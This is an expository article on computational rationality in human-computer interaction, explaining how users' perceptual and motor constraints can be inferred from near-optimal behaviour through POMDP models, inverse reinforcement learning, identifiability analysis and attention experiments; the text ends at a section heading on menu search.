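# Inferring a user's cognitive constraints from near-optimal behaviour

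## Users as optimal decision-makers under constraints

According to computational rationality, a theory from cognitive science, people choose the behaviour with the highest expected utility that their constraints and environment allow. A constraint is a limit on what a person can perceive, do, remember or compute, such as blurred vision away from the centre of gaze or an unsteady hand. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, write these limits as numbers in a model, compute the best behaviour open to someone with those limits, and compare it with what users do. Computing the best behaviour from the limits is called the forward problem. The inverse problem is to infer, from observed behaviour such as a log of clicks or a recording of eye movements, the limits under which that behaviour would have been the best available.

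In the textbook chapter *Rationality*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) give the example of a user looking for "Print" in a menu. The user's eyes take in only part of the menu at each fixation (the pause between two eye movements), though the whole menu may seem to be in view, and every fixation takes time. They suggest scoring the search by giving 100 points for finding the target and subtracting 1 for each wrong command looked at.

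Suppose the menu has eight commands in two groups of four, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere. A user who reads from the top needs 4.5 fixations on average. A user who can tell from the first command whether the target is in the first group can skip to the second group when it is not, and needs only 3 on average. Under the textbook's scoring, reading from the top earns 96.5 points and skipping earns 98. Skipping helps only a user who recognises the groups, so a user who cannot might as well read from the top. The two users have the same menu and the same goal, but they behave differently because their constraints differ.

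A model of this kind has three inputs. The environment covers the layout of the menu and where targets tend to be. The reward is the number that the modelled user tries to maximise, including costs such as time and effort. The constraints are the third. The output is a policy, a rule that says which action the user takes given what the user currently believes or sees. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, gave the general definition, which in simplified notation is

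π\*(θ) = argmax over π in Π(θ) of E[U]

Here θ stands for the constraints, Π(θ) for the set of policies someone with those constraints could carry out, and E[U] for a policy's average utility in the environment. The set Π(θ) is smaller than the set of all conceivable policies, and π\*(θ) is the policy in Π(θ) with the highest E[U].

The scientist searches Π(θ) for π\*, the policy that earns the most reward. Users need not do this calculation in their heads, since practice, instruction or evolution may have led them to the same policy. The scientist chooses π\* without using the observed behaviour, so it may or may not resemble what people did.

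Lewis and colleagues took the core of this theory from artificial intelligence, where in 1995 Russell and Subramanian had defined a "bounded optimal" agent as one that runs the best program its machinery can run. They chose a new name because Herbert Simon's older term, "bounded rationality", had come to suggest rejecting optimality altogether. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) count a 2015 paper by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum among the theory's seminal works. The reference point for HCI is *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, in which Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022) recast the field's old question of how the mind processes information as one of how people adapt to the limits of cognition, devices and the environment.

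### The decision problem, step by step

Most models in HCI express the theory as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models acting in steps when the true state is only partly visible. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a POMDP, and the menu has an example of each.

1. The world is in some state s. In the menu, the state is the position of the target together with the point where the eyes rest.
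2. The user receives an observation o, which depends on the state only with some probability, O(o | s). A glance at a command may leave its meaning unclear.
3. The user updates a belief b, a probability for every possible state.
4. The policy turns the belief into an action a, such as a fixation on the fifth command or a click.
5. The action brings a reward R(s, a), and the state changes with probability T(s′ | s, a). The cycle then starts again.

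The user maximises the sum of rewards over all the steps, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Step 3 follows Bayes' rule:

bₜ(s) ∝ O(oₜ | s) × Σ T(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s′), summed over all earlier states s′

The user works out how the state has probably changed since the last step, then gives more weight to the states that would make the new observation likely. Before the first fixation, each of the eight positions has a probability of 1/8. Suppose the user looks at the first command, sees that it is not the target, and judges that the target belongs to the other group. If such judgements are always right, the target is certain to be in that group. If they are right 80% of the time, the probability is 84%. If the user is guessing, it is 57%, because four of the seven remaining commands are in that group.

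The reliability of that judgement is a constraint, modelled as observation noise in O. Motor noise belongs in T, since an unsteady finger makes it uncertain where a press will land. Slow eye movements increase the time penalty in R. Forgetting acts between the observation and the belief. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, the user reasons correctly from what they still remember. Chandramouli and colleagues call all of these limits the user's internal environment. The policy has to adapt to it just as it adapts to the screen layout.

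Few realistic problems of this sort can be solved analytically, so modellers use reinforcement learning, which learns a policy by trial and error. A simulated user starts by acting almost at random. After each attempt, the program updates an estimate, usually written Q(b, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a when the belief is b. Actions that lead to good outcomes get higher estimates, so the simulated user takes them more often. Training typically takes millions of trials, according to Hornbæk and colleagues. The simulated user learns its search strategy without having it programmed in. It learns to scan a randomly ordered menu systematically, and to check the first item of a group and jump ahead when the menu is grouped. The training stands in for the experience that made the user skilled and does not describe how people learn menus.

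Real users also make mistakes, and many models allow for this by making the choice of action probabilistic. Zhu and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(τQ(b, a)). The user almost always takes the best action when τ is large, but often takes the second best when τ is small, though rarely a terrible one. Such behaviour is near-optimal in the sense that the user makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often.

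### When a strategy looks like a limit

The best argument for assuming optimality, even though people plainly fall short of it, is that without the assumption an experimenter can easily mistake a choice about how to do a task for a limit on what people can do. *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* (Howes, Lewis and Vera, 2009) starts from the fact that behaviour depends on both, and the experimenter may see only the behaviour.

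Their case was a long dispute over doing two things at once. A participant hears a tone, sees a pattern shortly afterwards, and must respond to the tone first and then the pattern. When the gap between the tone and the pattern shrinks, the second response slows down. Many psychologists attributed this to a fixed bottleneck that lets the mind select only one response at a time. Others replied that participants might be delaying the second response on purpose, because the instructions put the tone first.

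Howes and colleagues took ACT-R, a general simulation of human cognition with the bottleneck built in, and ran it with 12 different strategies for coordinating the two tasks. For one condition, at the shortest gap, the predicted time of the second response ranged from below 500 to above 700 milliseconds across strategies. Some strategies were consistent with the gap having no effect. Theorists had also relied heavily on a finer pattern, in which the extra time for a harder second task shrinks at short gaps. For one experiment, ACT-R's predicted shrinkage ranged from −9 to 84 milliseconds. A modeller free to pick the strategy could therefore have reported a good fit whether or not the effect was there, so the fit would have been very little evidence about the bottleneck.

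Participants were paid according to points. A successful pair of responses earned 100 points, minus one for every 10 milliseconds taken, and a wrong or reversed pair lost 100. Howes and colleagues calibrated a simulated architecture to each participant on separate data, then computed which strategy would earn that participant the most before looking at the responses they wanted to explain. This meant they could not adjust the strategy to fit those responses. Lewis and colleagues report that the predictions accounted for between 77% and 89% of the variance in the second response, depending on the experiment, and that an architecture with a bottleneck fit the data better than one without. However, optimal strategies on both architectures produced the slowing, so even with the strategy fixed, the slowing alone does not prove there is a bottleneck.

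Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge that the approach assumes optimality without testing it. When a prediction fails, the theorist revises the constraints, so a user who is careless or has never discovered the better strategy will look like one with a weaker memory or noisier vision. The assumption is safest under conditions like those of the two-response experiments, with thousands of practice trials, explicit feedback and a stated payoff. Someone choosing a menu command at work has had plenty of practice but has no payoff table, so the modeller must guess the reward. This brings back some of the modelling freedom that the assumption was meant to remove.

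There is evidence that people can adapt very finely under the right conditions. In a reading task that Lewis and colleagues describe, participants saw six four-letter strings and pressed a button to say whether all were words. Three payment schemes weighted speed and accuracy differently, and each depended only on the button press. Even so, how long participants looked at single strings differed reliably between the speed and accuracy schemes, as the optimal policies predicted. Removing the delays of the eye-movement system from the model and recomputing the optimal policy made its predictions worse.

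### From behaviour back to constraints

The reading model had one constraint whose value nobody had fixed in advance, the amount of noise in perception. Lewis and colleagues computed the optimal policy for a range of noise levels and checked how closely each one's predictions matched the human data. This is already a rudimentary solution to the inverse problem. The usual formal statement is Bayesian. Let Y be the observed behaviour and θ the constraints; the goal is p(θ | Y), the probability of the constraints given the behaviour, and Bayes' rule gives

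p(θ | Y) ∝ p(Y | θ) × p(θ)

The factor p(Y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with constraints θ, following the best policy for those constraints, would have behaved as the real user did. The prior p(θ) describes how plausible each value of θ was before anyone saw the behaviour, based, for instance, on earlier experiments. The result, p(θ | Y), is the posterior. Papers often report only the most probable θ, where the posterior is highest, but the spread of the posterior matters as much, because a wide posterior means that quite different constraints would explain the data nearly as well.

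In the menu example, suppose θ has two values, one for a user who recognises the groups and one for a user who does not. Long eye movements carry a small extra penalty, so a user who does not recognise the groups does best to read straight down. Both kinds of user follow their best policy nine times in ten and otherwise make the other kind's move. The target is in the second group, and the user looks at the first command and then jumps to the fifth. The likelihood of the jump is 0.9 for a user who recognises groups and 0.1 for one who does not. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of recognition is 0.9. If earlier studies suggest that only one user in five recognises such groups, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and a second jump in another search raises it to 0.95. Most actual constraints are continuous, and the likelihood is seldom this easy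 to compute.

Two better-known methods also start from observed behaviour. Imitation learning fits a policy directly, as a mapping from situations to actions. It may predict the next click very well in menus like those in the data, but it gives no reason for the click, and so little guidance about a menu with a different design. Inverse reinforcement learning does look for a reason, and in its ordinary form finds it in the reward: it takes the person's abilities as known and asks what the person must want. (Usage varies. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, apply the name to their own inference of constraints.)

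The choice of method affects design decisions. A user might read every grouped menu from top to bottom. Imitation produces a model that does the same. Reward inference that assumes perfect recognition of the groups has to explain the habit as a preference, perhaps that the user does not mind the extra time. Constraint inference can explain it as poor recognition. If a designer then gives each group its own colour, a user who had trouble recognising the groups should start to jump between them, while a user who does not mind the extra time has no reason to change. To predict whether the colours are worth adding, the designer needs an estimate that separates ability from preference.

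The estimates can also describe individuals. Published values, such as the length of a fixation, generally hold for a population, and Kangasrääsiö and colleagues point out that nobody could fit a model to a particular person from the literature alone. With individual estimates, software could adapt to its user. Zhu and colleagues envisage an assistant that infers how quickly someone forgets and then decides whether to give a small reminder or tell the person the next step. Such an assistant changes the situation it is predicting, because people adjust to help. For this reason, Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue in *Towards machines that understand people* that a cooperative machine must both estimate its partner's current state and predict how the partner will adapt to the machine's actions. A model built on constraints is suited to this, at least in principle, because the person's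 limits stay roughly the same and the modeller can compute a new best policy for the new situation.

Psychologists want the estimates so they can test theories. To compare two accounts of menu search fairly, a researcher must first find the best parameter values for each, because a good theory may fit the data poorly if its values are badly chosen. The researcher must also refit a theory after every change to it. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) treats this refitting as the main bottleneck now that neural networks can fit a single model quickly. It introduces a network trained across a space of model variants, so that a researcher can change an assumption without training a new network.

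## Why recovering the constraints is harder than predicting the behaviour

A program can learn to predict a user's next click from recorded clicks, but logs don't record constraints such as the noise in the user's vision. The analyst has to try out values and see which one fits the behaviour best, as Lewis and colleagues did with their reading model. This is difficult partly because it takes a lot of computing, and partly because people with different constraints can behave in exactly the same way, a problem that faster computers don't solve.

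### Learning inside the search

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether more or less noise in the eye movements would explain a recording better. With an ordinary statistical model, the analyst changes one number in a formula and reads off the new prediction. In a computational rationality model, changing the number also changes which policy is best, so the simulated user has to learn the task again. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, give an example in which the user points by looking at a target. If the eye movements are noisy, the best policy is to aim short of the target and then make a small correction, because overshooting takes more time on average. An analyst who raised the noise but kept the old policy would not predict this, and would mistake a real user's sensible undershooting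 for a bias.

Each step of the search for θ therefore requires another search, for π\*(θ). Four constraints with ten candidate values each make 10,000 combinations. At an hour of training per combination, trying them all on one machine would take more than a year. A single simulation of the menu model that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues studied takes several hours. Researchers avoid this exhaustive search by trying only a few well-chosen candidates, or by training one policy that takes θ as an input so that it covers many users. Networks trained on simulated users depend on the range of users in their training data, so a badly chosen prior can make the estimates inaccurate.

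The best policy can also change abruptly as a constraint changes. In the eight-command menu, a user who recognises the groups saves three fixations on average by jumping to the second group instead of reading on in order. If the jump carries a penalty of less than three fixations, the best policy is to jump, whatever the exact penalty. Above three, the best policy switches to reading in order. An algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps, by checking whether a nearby value fits better, can't tell which way to move when all the nearby values predict the same behaviour.

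Once the analyst has a policy, they must compute how likely the observed behaviour is under it. This is hard because the user's actions depend on what the user saw and believed, which the log doesn't record. Take the user who looks at the first command and then jumps to the fifth, when the target is in the second group. Suppose the user judges correctly 80% of the time whether the target belongs to the group they are looking at. They jump 90% of the time after judging that it belongs to the other group, and 10% of the time otherwise. The analyst sees the jump but not the judgement, so they have to add the probabilities of jumping after a correct judgement and after an incorrect one, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

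That sum has two terms. With six glances and ten possible percepts at each glance, it has a million. If the analyst can see every state s and action a, the general form is

p(Y | θ) = Σ Π T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × O(oₜ | sₜ) × π\*(aₜ | bₜ)

where the product runs over the time steps, the sum runs over every possible sequence of percepts o, and the belief bₜ depends on all the percepts up to that point. Percepts such as the apparent position of a button are continuous, which turns the sum into an integral that rarely has a formula. Many HCI studies record even less, perhaps only how long each search took. The analyst then also has to add up every sequence of eye movements that would have taken that long.

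Kangasrääsiö and colleagues call the inference of constraints from optimal behaviour "exceedingly difficult" and note that earlier methods needed precise records of states and actions. They used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which replaces the likelihood with a comparison of simulated and observed data. The analyst simulates users with different constraints and favours the constraints whose simulated data most resemble the observed data. This works for any model that can produce simulated data, but the analyst has to choose which features to compare, and the estimate can't use any information those features omit. The analyst also has to train a separate policy for each candidate set of constraints before simulating users with it.

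Several policies may also be almost equally good. In an ungrouped menu, for example, reading from the bottom is as quick on average as reading from the top. A learning algorithm will settle on one order for reasons unrelated to the user's constraints, such as the random numbers at the start of training. Repeated training of the menu model produced different search patterns in this way. If the algorithm settles on reading from the top, the model will give a very low probability to the behaviour of someone who reads from the bottom, even with the correct constraints. Making the simulated choices probabilistic only partly helps, because it spreads the probability over every good next step, while a real reader tends to stick to one order.

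### Same glances, different users

Identifiability is a separate problem from computation. A constraint is identifiable if different values of it produce different patterns of data. If two values produce the same pattern, no amount of data would let the analyst choose between them. An example that can be solved by hand shows how this happens.

A user has to judge the height of a bar on a screen. Each glance gives a reading with random noise of standard deviation σ, and the user averages n glances, so the mean squared error is σ²/n. Each glance also has a price c. The user chooses n to minimise

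σ²/n + cn

Each extra glance reduces the error but adds a penalty c. The total is smallest when its derivative, −σ²/n² + c, is zero, so the best number of glances is n = σ/√c.

User A has σ = 4 and c = 1, and so takes 4 glances. User B sees half as well, with σ = 8, and minds each glance four times as much, with c = 4, so the best number for B is 8/√4, which is also 4. This number is enough to predict how often each of them will look at the bar. A designer also needs to know σ and c, because the total cost at the optimum is 2σ√c, which is 8 for A and 32 for B. A clearer display that halved the noise would reduce the total cost by 4 for A and by 16 for B.

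A's mean squared error is 16/4 = 4, and B's is 64/4 = 16. The analyst can use this difference only if they know the true height of the bar, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but often impossible in a log of everyday work.

An analyst who has only the number of glances has one equation with two unknowns. A common remedy is to fix one of the unknowns at a plausible value. If the analyst assumes c = 1 for B, then σ = n√c = 4, which is half the true value. The analyst can't detect this error from the number of glances, because a model with these values reproduces B's four glances exactly.

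With the glances and the error e together, there are two equations, and they always have a solution:

σ = √(ne) and c = e/n

The formulas return some σ and c for any positive number of glances n and mean squared error e. This helps with estimation, but it means that data from a single condition cannot show that a user is not optimising. User C, for example, has σ = 4 and takes ten glances at everything out of habit, without ever weighing time against accuracy. C's mean squared error is 1.6, so the formulas return σ = 4 and c = 0.16, which fit the data perfectly. The estimate of σ is right because it relies only on C averaging the glances, not on optimality. The estimate of c is meaningless because it describes a trade-off that C never makes.

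The experimenter could show this by adding a blank pause, so that each glance takes four times as long. If the user's penalty for a glance is proportional to time, it rises from c to 4c, and the best number of glances halves to σ/√(4c). B should then drop to 2 glances, with the error rate rising to 32, while C will go on taking ten.

A user can pass this test without being optimal. User D has the same σ and c as A but always takes twice the optimal number of glances, 8 in this case. The analyst measures an error of 2 and concludes that σ = 4 and c = 0.25. When the pause quadruples the true price, D takes 4 glances, exactly half as many, and passes. A fee per glance could expose D if D earns points for accuracy and pays the fee in points. The analyst, who believes the price is 0.25, charges a fee of 0.75 to quadruple it and expects 4 glances. D's real price rises from 1 to only 1.75, so D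 takes about 6. The fee exposes D because it adds a known amount to the price, whereas the pause multiplies an unknown price.

Similar ambiguities occur in realistic models. Keurulainen and colleagues flag a potential identifiability problem in their gaze-pointing model, where the user has noise both in seeing the target and in moving the eyes. If the two sources of noise are independent and add together, standard deviations of 3 and 4 give a total of 5, whichever source has the larger one. To separate them, the analyst needs a condition that affects one source more than the other.

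### Planners and rewards

User D, who seems to place little value on time because of excess glances, is a small example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, so it includes the person's skills, biases and memory limits. The analyst observes the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover p and R.

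Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy is not enough to recover their constraints. Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing the person in more situations does not necessarily help, since an equally contrived planner could match their behaviour there too.

No one would take such a planner seriously, and the obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. The main result of the paper is that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For someone who reads every menu from top to bottom, at least three absurd explanations are very short:

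- The person has no preferences whatever and reads from top to bottom regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each downward step as such, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes each downward step, and always does what they dislike most.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to compute the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each consists of that description and a few lines of code. A sensible explanation has to specify more, such as how strong each bias is and how much it harms the person in each situation. A rule that favours short programs will therefore tend to select the absurd explanations.

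Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. The counterpart reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. Its program is at most a few symbols longer, but the inferred wishes are the exact opposite of the person's real ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd explanations and the mirror image for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person, which suggests that the observed behaviour does not determine those judgements. The conjecture is plausible, but the mirror image makes the constraints hard to recover even without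 it.

In computational rationality, the constraints θ are part of the planner. The theory excludes a user who ignores rewards and a user who pursues what they dislike, because neither does the best they can. It does not exclude a user with excellent eyesight who enjoys reading downwards, since reading downwards is optimal for that user. To rule this out, the analyst must also assume something about the reward, for example that it depends only on time and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, meaning that observation alone cannot supply them. They argue that people must share some such assumptions, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree.

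For problems in HCI, psychology can supply the missing assumptions from outside. Other experiments have measured how long fixations last and how vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, and an experimenter can set much of the reward through instructions and pay. Armstrong and Mindermann consider computational rationality as a source of assumptions about planners, but doubt that it would work in practice, partly because it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to an ambitious version of the theory, in which a bias counts as optimal because it was useful in an ancestral environment. A menu experiment with a stated target and reward doesn't need that version. Outside evidence helps less with the value a user places on time than with visual noise, because we can learn little from a laboratory measurement of eyesight about how much a particular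 user minds one more second at work.

### Learning the biases from data

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an analyst who attributes the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. Since nobody has a complete list of such biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the behaviour.

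The method needs assumptions to avoid the impossibility result. It assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also uses the person's known rewards in some of the tasks. Another assumes that the person is close to optimal, and implements this by first training the network on simulated optimal behaviour.

The test used simulated people moving through random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned only a short way ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and half also chose their actions with some randomness. Each method inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues then computed how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

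| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. The method with no near-optimal start learned the rewards worst, yet it predicted behaviour best when Shah and colleagues tested each method on new grids with the walls moved. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of the actions, against 63.6% for the method with the start, and it also did better for each of the five biased demonstrators without randomness.

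Learning the planner introduced errors of its own, because the network could only plan approximately. All the methods in the table used this network. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the inferred rewards were better for every biased demonstrator without randomness, at between 87.5% and 98.9% of the maximum. For those demonstrators, an exact model with a slightly wrong assumption worked better than a flexible model that had to learn everything. But the exact planner fell to 8.7% for a demonstrator who was merely noisy, so it matters a great deal how the demonstrator departs from optimal behaviour. The demonstrators and their biases were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that the planner stays the same.

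A departure from rationality can even help an analyst who knows its form, because it can make people with different rewards act differently where their optimal choices would be the same. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with two prizes, worth 1 and 4, and a hole that makes it risky to go after either. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize.

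### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Analysts rarely know a person's bias exactly. They usually have an approximate model of how people turn rewards into actions, and need to know how much an error in it matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning. They suppose the analyst has unlimited data but assumes one model of behaviour while the person follows another, and ask whether the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

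If the analyst assumes perfect optimality, the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies only when the person is perfectly optimal. If the analyst instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, the exponential choice rule that Zhu and colleagues use, the guarantee holds for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. But if the analyst needs a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, the only thing they can safely get wrong is how noisy the choices are.

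None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The reason is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, even when the model is right. Let Φ assign an arbitrary number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. This gives the user a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when they leave. Over a whole sequence of steps the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies and the user's behaviour stay the same. An analyst may therefore infer a reward that includes such bonuses, which is normally harmless. But the bonuses cancel only for the γ that the analyst assumed. If the user's true discount factor is different, the remainder can change which policy is best.

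Motor noise is a constraint that forms part of the transition probabilities, so an analyst who underestimates it when inferring someone's preferences makes an error that these models are not robust to. Designers face a related problem because changing the interface usually changes the transitions. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies after such a change, even if the model of behaviour was correct.

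In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The earlier results required exactly the right policies, but this paper measures error as a distance between reward functions, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

A wrong assumption about the reward causes a much smaller error in the glance example. The inferred noise is n√c, so an analyst who sets the penalty c 10% too high overestimates the noise by about 5%. The error is smaller because the glance model has only one unknown penalty, whereas the theorems allow for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that their negative results may not hold when the analyst can narrow down the rewards. For instance, if only one kind of step carries any reward,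 a wrong discount factor can be harmless. An HCI model whose reward consists of time and errors therefore has some protection, provided that users care only about those two things.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) places these theorems among related findings, two of which bear directly on constraints. Freedman and colleagues showed that a wrong assumption about which options a person could choose from is in some cases catastrophic. In computational rationality, the constraints determine those options. Cao and colleagues found that combining observations from several environments makes the reward less ambiguous. Extra environments help there because the analyst already knows how the person plans, but they need not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the analyst lacks that knowledge. *Human irrationality*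 confirmed empirically that wrong models can cause large errors, and Skalse and Abate report that these errors shrink as the models become more accurate. This is a practical reason to improve an imperfect model of the user, although there is no general guarantee that a small improvement will be enough.

### Testing optimal attention with incentives

Economists have a version of the same problem, because ordinary choice data mix up what people like with what they notice (Caplin, 2016, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*). A shopper who buys the more expensive of two similar products may prefer it or may have missed the price. Experimenters can do better by recording which option was right as well as which was chosen, so that they know how often a person picks each option when it is right and when it is wrong. The error in the glance example gave the same kind of information.

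In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out which data of this kind are consistent with optimal but costly attention. In their model, a person decides how much attention to pay, bears the cost, and then makes the best choice given what they have learned. The data fit some version of the model if they satisfy two conditions, which the analyst can check without knowing the cost of attention or even its mathematical form. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two conditions.

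One condition is that no change of action would help. When a participant answers "more red balls", that answer must pay at least as well on average as "more blue balls" would have on the same occasions. A participant who fails this condition is not making good use of what they learned, however much that was.

The other condition is that no reshuffling of attention between tasks would help. Let a correct answer pay r₁ in one task and r₂ in another that is otherwise identical, and let the participant's accuracy be q₁ and q₂. If the participant had swapped the attention they paid to the two tasks, the total cost of attention would have been the same. The swap must therefore not increase the total payoff:

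r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ ≥ r₁q₂ + r₂q₁, which is the same as (r₁ − r₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0

The test requires that accuracy not fall when the reward rises. With more than two tasks, it also covers longer chains of swaps. The cost of attention drops out of the comparison, so the analyst does not have to guess it, whereas the analyst of user B had to guess c. Leaving the cost unspecified also makes the test lenient. Passing shows only that some cost of attention would explain the data, and user D, who makes twice the optimal number of glances, would pass.

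Caplin, Martin and colleagues ask whether a person's perceptual capacity is fixed, a stricter question that is close to the concerns of HCI. By their definition, someone with a fixed capacity always has the same set of ways to learn about the world, can use any of them without extra effort, and picks the one with the highest payoff for the task. So switching to the way of learning they chose in one task can never improve their payoff in another. If the tasks differ only in the reward for a correct answer, the person's accuracy must be the same at every reward.

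They applied this to published experiments, including one by Dean and Neligh in which 52 participants saw 100 red and blue balls, split 51 to 49, and said which colour was more common. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a one per cent chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose with the reward, from about 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%. If participants had been as attentive in the 5-point task as in the 40-point task, they would have earned 3.55 points on average instead of 3.34. The data are consistent with costly attention and inconsistent with a fixed capacity (p < 0.01).

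A fixed capacity also failed to explain the results when participants counted between 38 and 42 dots, and when they decided whether a display held more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. The shapes data do not fit costly attention perfectly, since accuracy fell from 69% to 68% between the two highest rewards. Each participant saw only a few displays at those rewards, so the drop may be due to chance. In a task about checking equations, the data did not rule out a fixed capacity, but participants were already more than 80% correct at the lowest reward and had little room to improve.

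When participants instead judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, higher rewards made little or no difference to their accuracy (p = 0.54). Caplin, Martin and colleagues suggest that people may reach their perceptual limit in this task even for a small reward, or that further improvement would take more effort than the rewards were worth. People can correct a mistake in counting dots by counting again, but they have no comparable way to check an angle by eye. In the shapes experiment, accuracy also responded less to rewards when the task was harder. All these results pool the participants, so they do not show whether everyone responded a little to the rewards or some people responded a lot.

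A person can fail the test for a fixed capacity even if the noise in their vision does not change with pay. User A's σ is always 4, but if accuracy became four times as valuable, A would take 8 glances instead of 4, and the mean squared error would drop from 4 to 2. A would fail the test because σ limits the accuracy of a single glance, and A can take more glances. Caplin, Martin and Marx applied the test in 2025 to an algorithm that identifies pneumonia in chest X-rays. Changing the penalties for its errors in training changed how much it learned, so it also failed the test for a fixed capacity, although it satisfied both conditions for costly attention.

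A modeller who records the glances as well as the errors can test whether σ is a real property of the user's eyes. If it is, √(ne) should be the same at every level of reward, even as n and e change. With only the errors, the modeller would see accuracy improve but could not tell whether the user saw better or looked longer. Until someone has done that check, it is safer to reuse an estimate of perceptual noise at a different level of reward for a task like judging angles than for one like counting dots.

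## Menu search: constraints inferred from click times

Many of the examples so far have used a menu of eight commands in two groups of four. In one of the first attempts to infer the constraints of a computational rationality model, analysts used data from an experiment in which participants searched menus with this layout. They used only the time each search took.

### A simulated user learns to search

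Chen, Bailly and colleagues (2015) built the model in *The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour*. The simulated user searches for a target command and has ten possible actions at each step: look at any of the eight commands, select the command they are looking at, or declare that the target is not in the menu. In earlier models of menu search, the modeller wrote the strategy by hand, for instance as one rule that moves the eyes to the next command and another that moves them to a random one. Chen and colleagues specified only what the user can see and the penalty for each action, then used reinforcement learning to find the strategy.

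When the user looks at a command, they learn how closely its meaning is related to the target, on a four-level scale based on people's ratings. They may also notice whether a command is the same length as the target, with probability 0.95 for the command at the centre of gaze, 0.89 for the ones directly above and below, and zero for the rest. The user remembers everything they have seen during the search.

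A correct answer earns 10,000 points, a wrong one loses 10,000, and each millisecond loses one point. Each fixation lasts 400 milliseconds, a value from an earlier study of menu search, and moving the eyes A degrees takes another 37 + 2.7A milliseconds. The commands were about 0.7 degrees apart, so moving to the next command takes 39 milliseconds and jumping four commands takes 45. Since long jumps take hardly any longer than short ones, users save time by looking at fewer commands.

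Chen and colleagues trained the simulated user with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The table could cover 800 million states, although the simulated user meets far fewer in practice. After 20 million practice searches, the score had stopped improving, and they ran the policy on 10,000 new menus to get its predictions. The simulated user gave the right answer 99% of the time, about as often as the participants did.

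They then compared the simulated eye movements with real ones. For each target position, they calculated the proportion of glances that landed on the target, which is higher when fewer glances go to other commands. The model accounted for 80% of the variation across positions in grouped menus, 84% in alphabetical menus and 65% in unordered ones. In grouped menus, both the simulated user and the participants were especially efficient when the target was first in its group. Chen and colleagues took the constraints from earlier research and the dimensions of the display, and did not adjust them to fit the participants' behaviour, so these results are good evidence for the forward model.

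### Keeping the candidates that resemble the data

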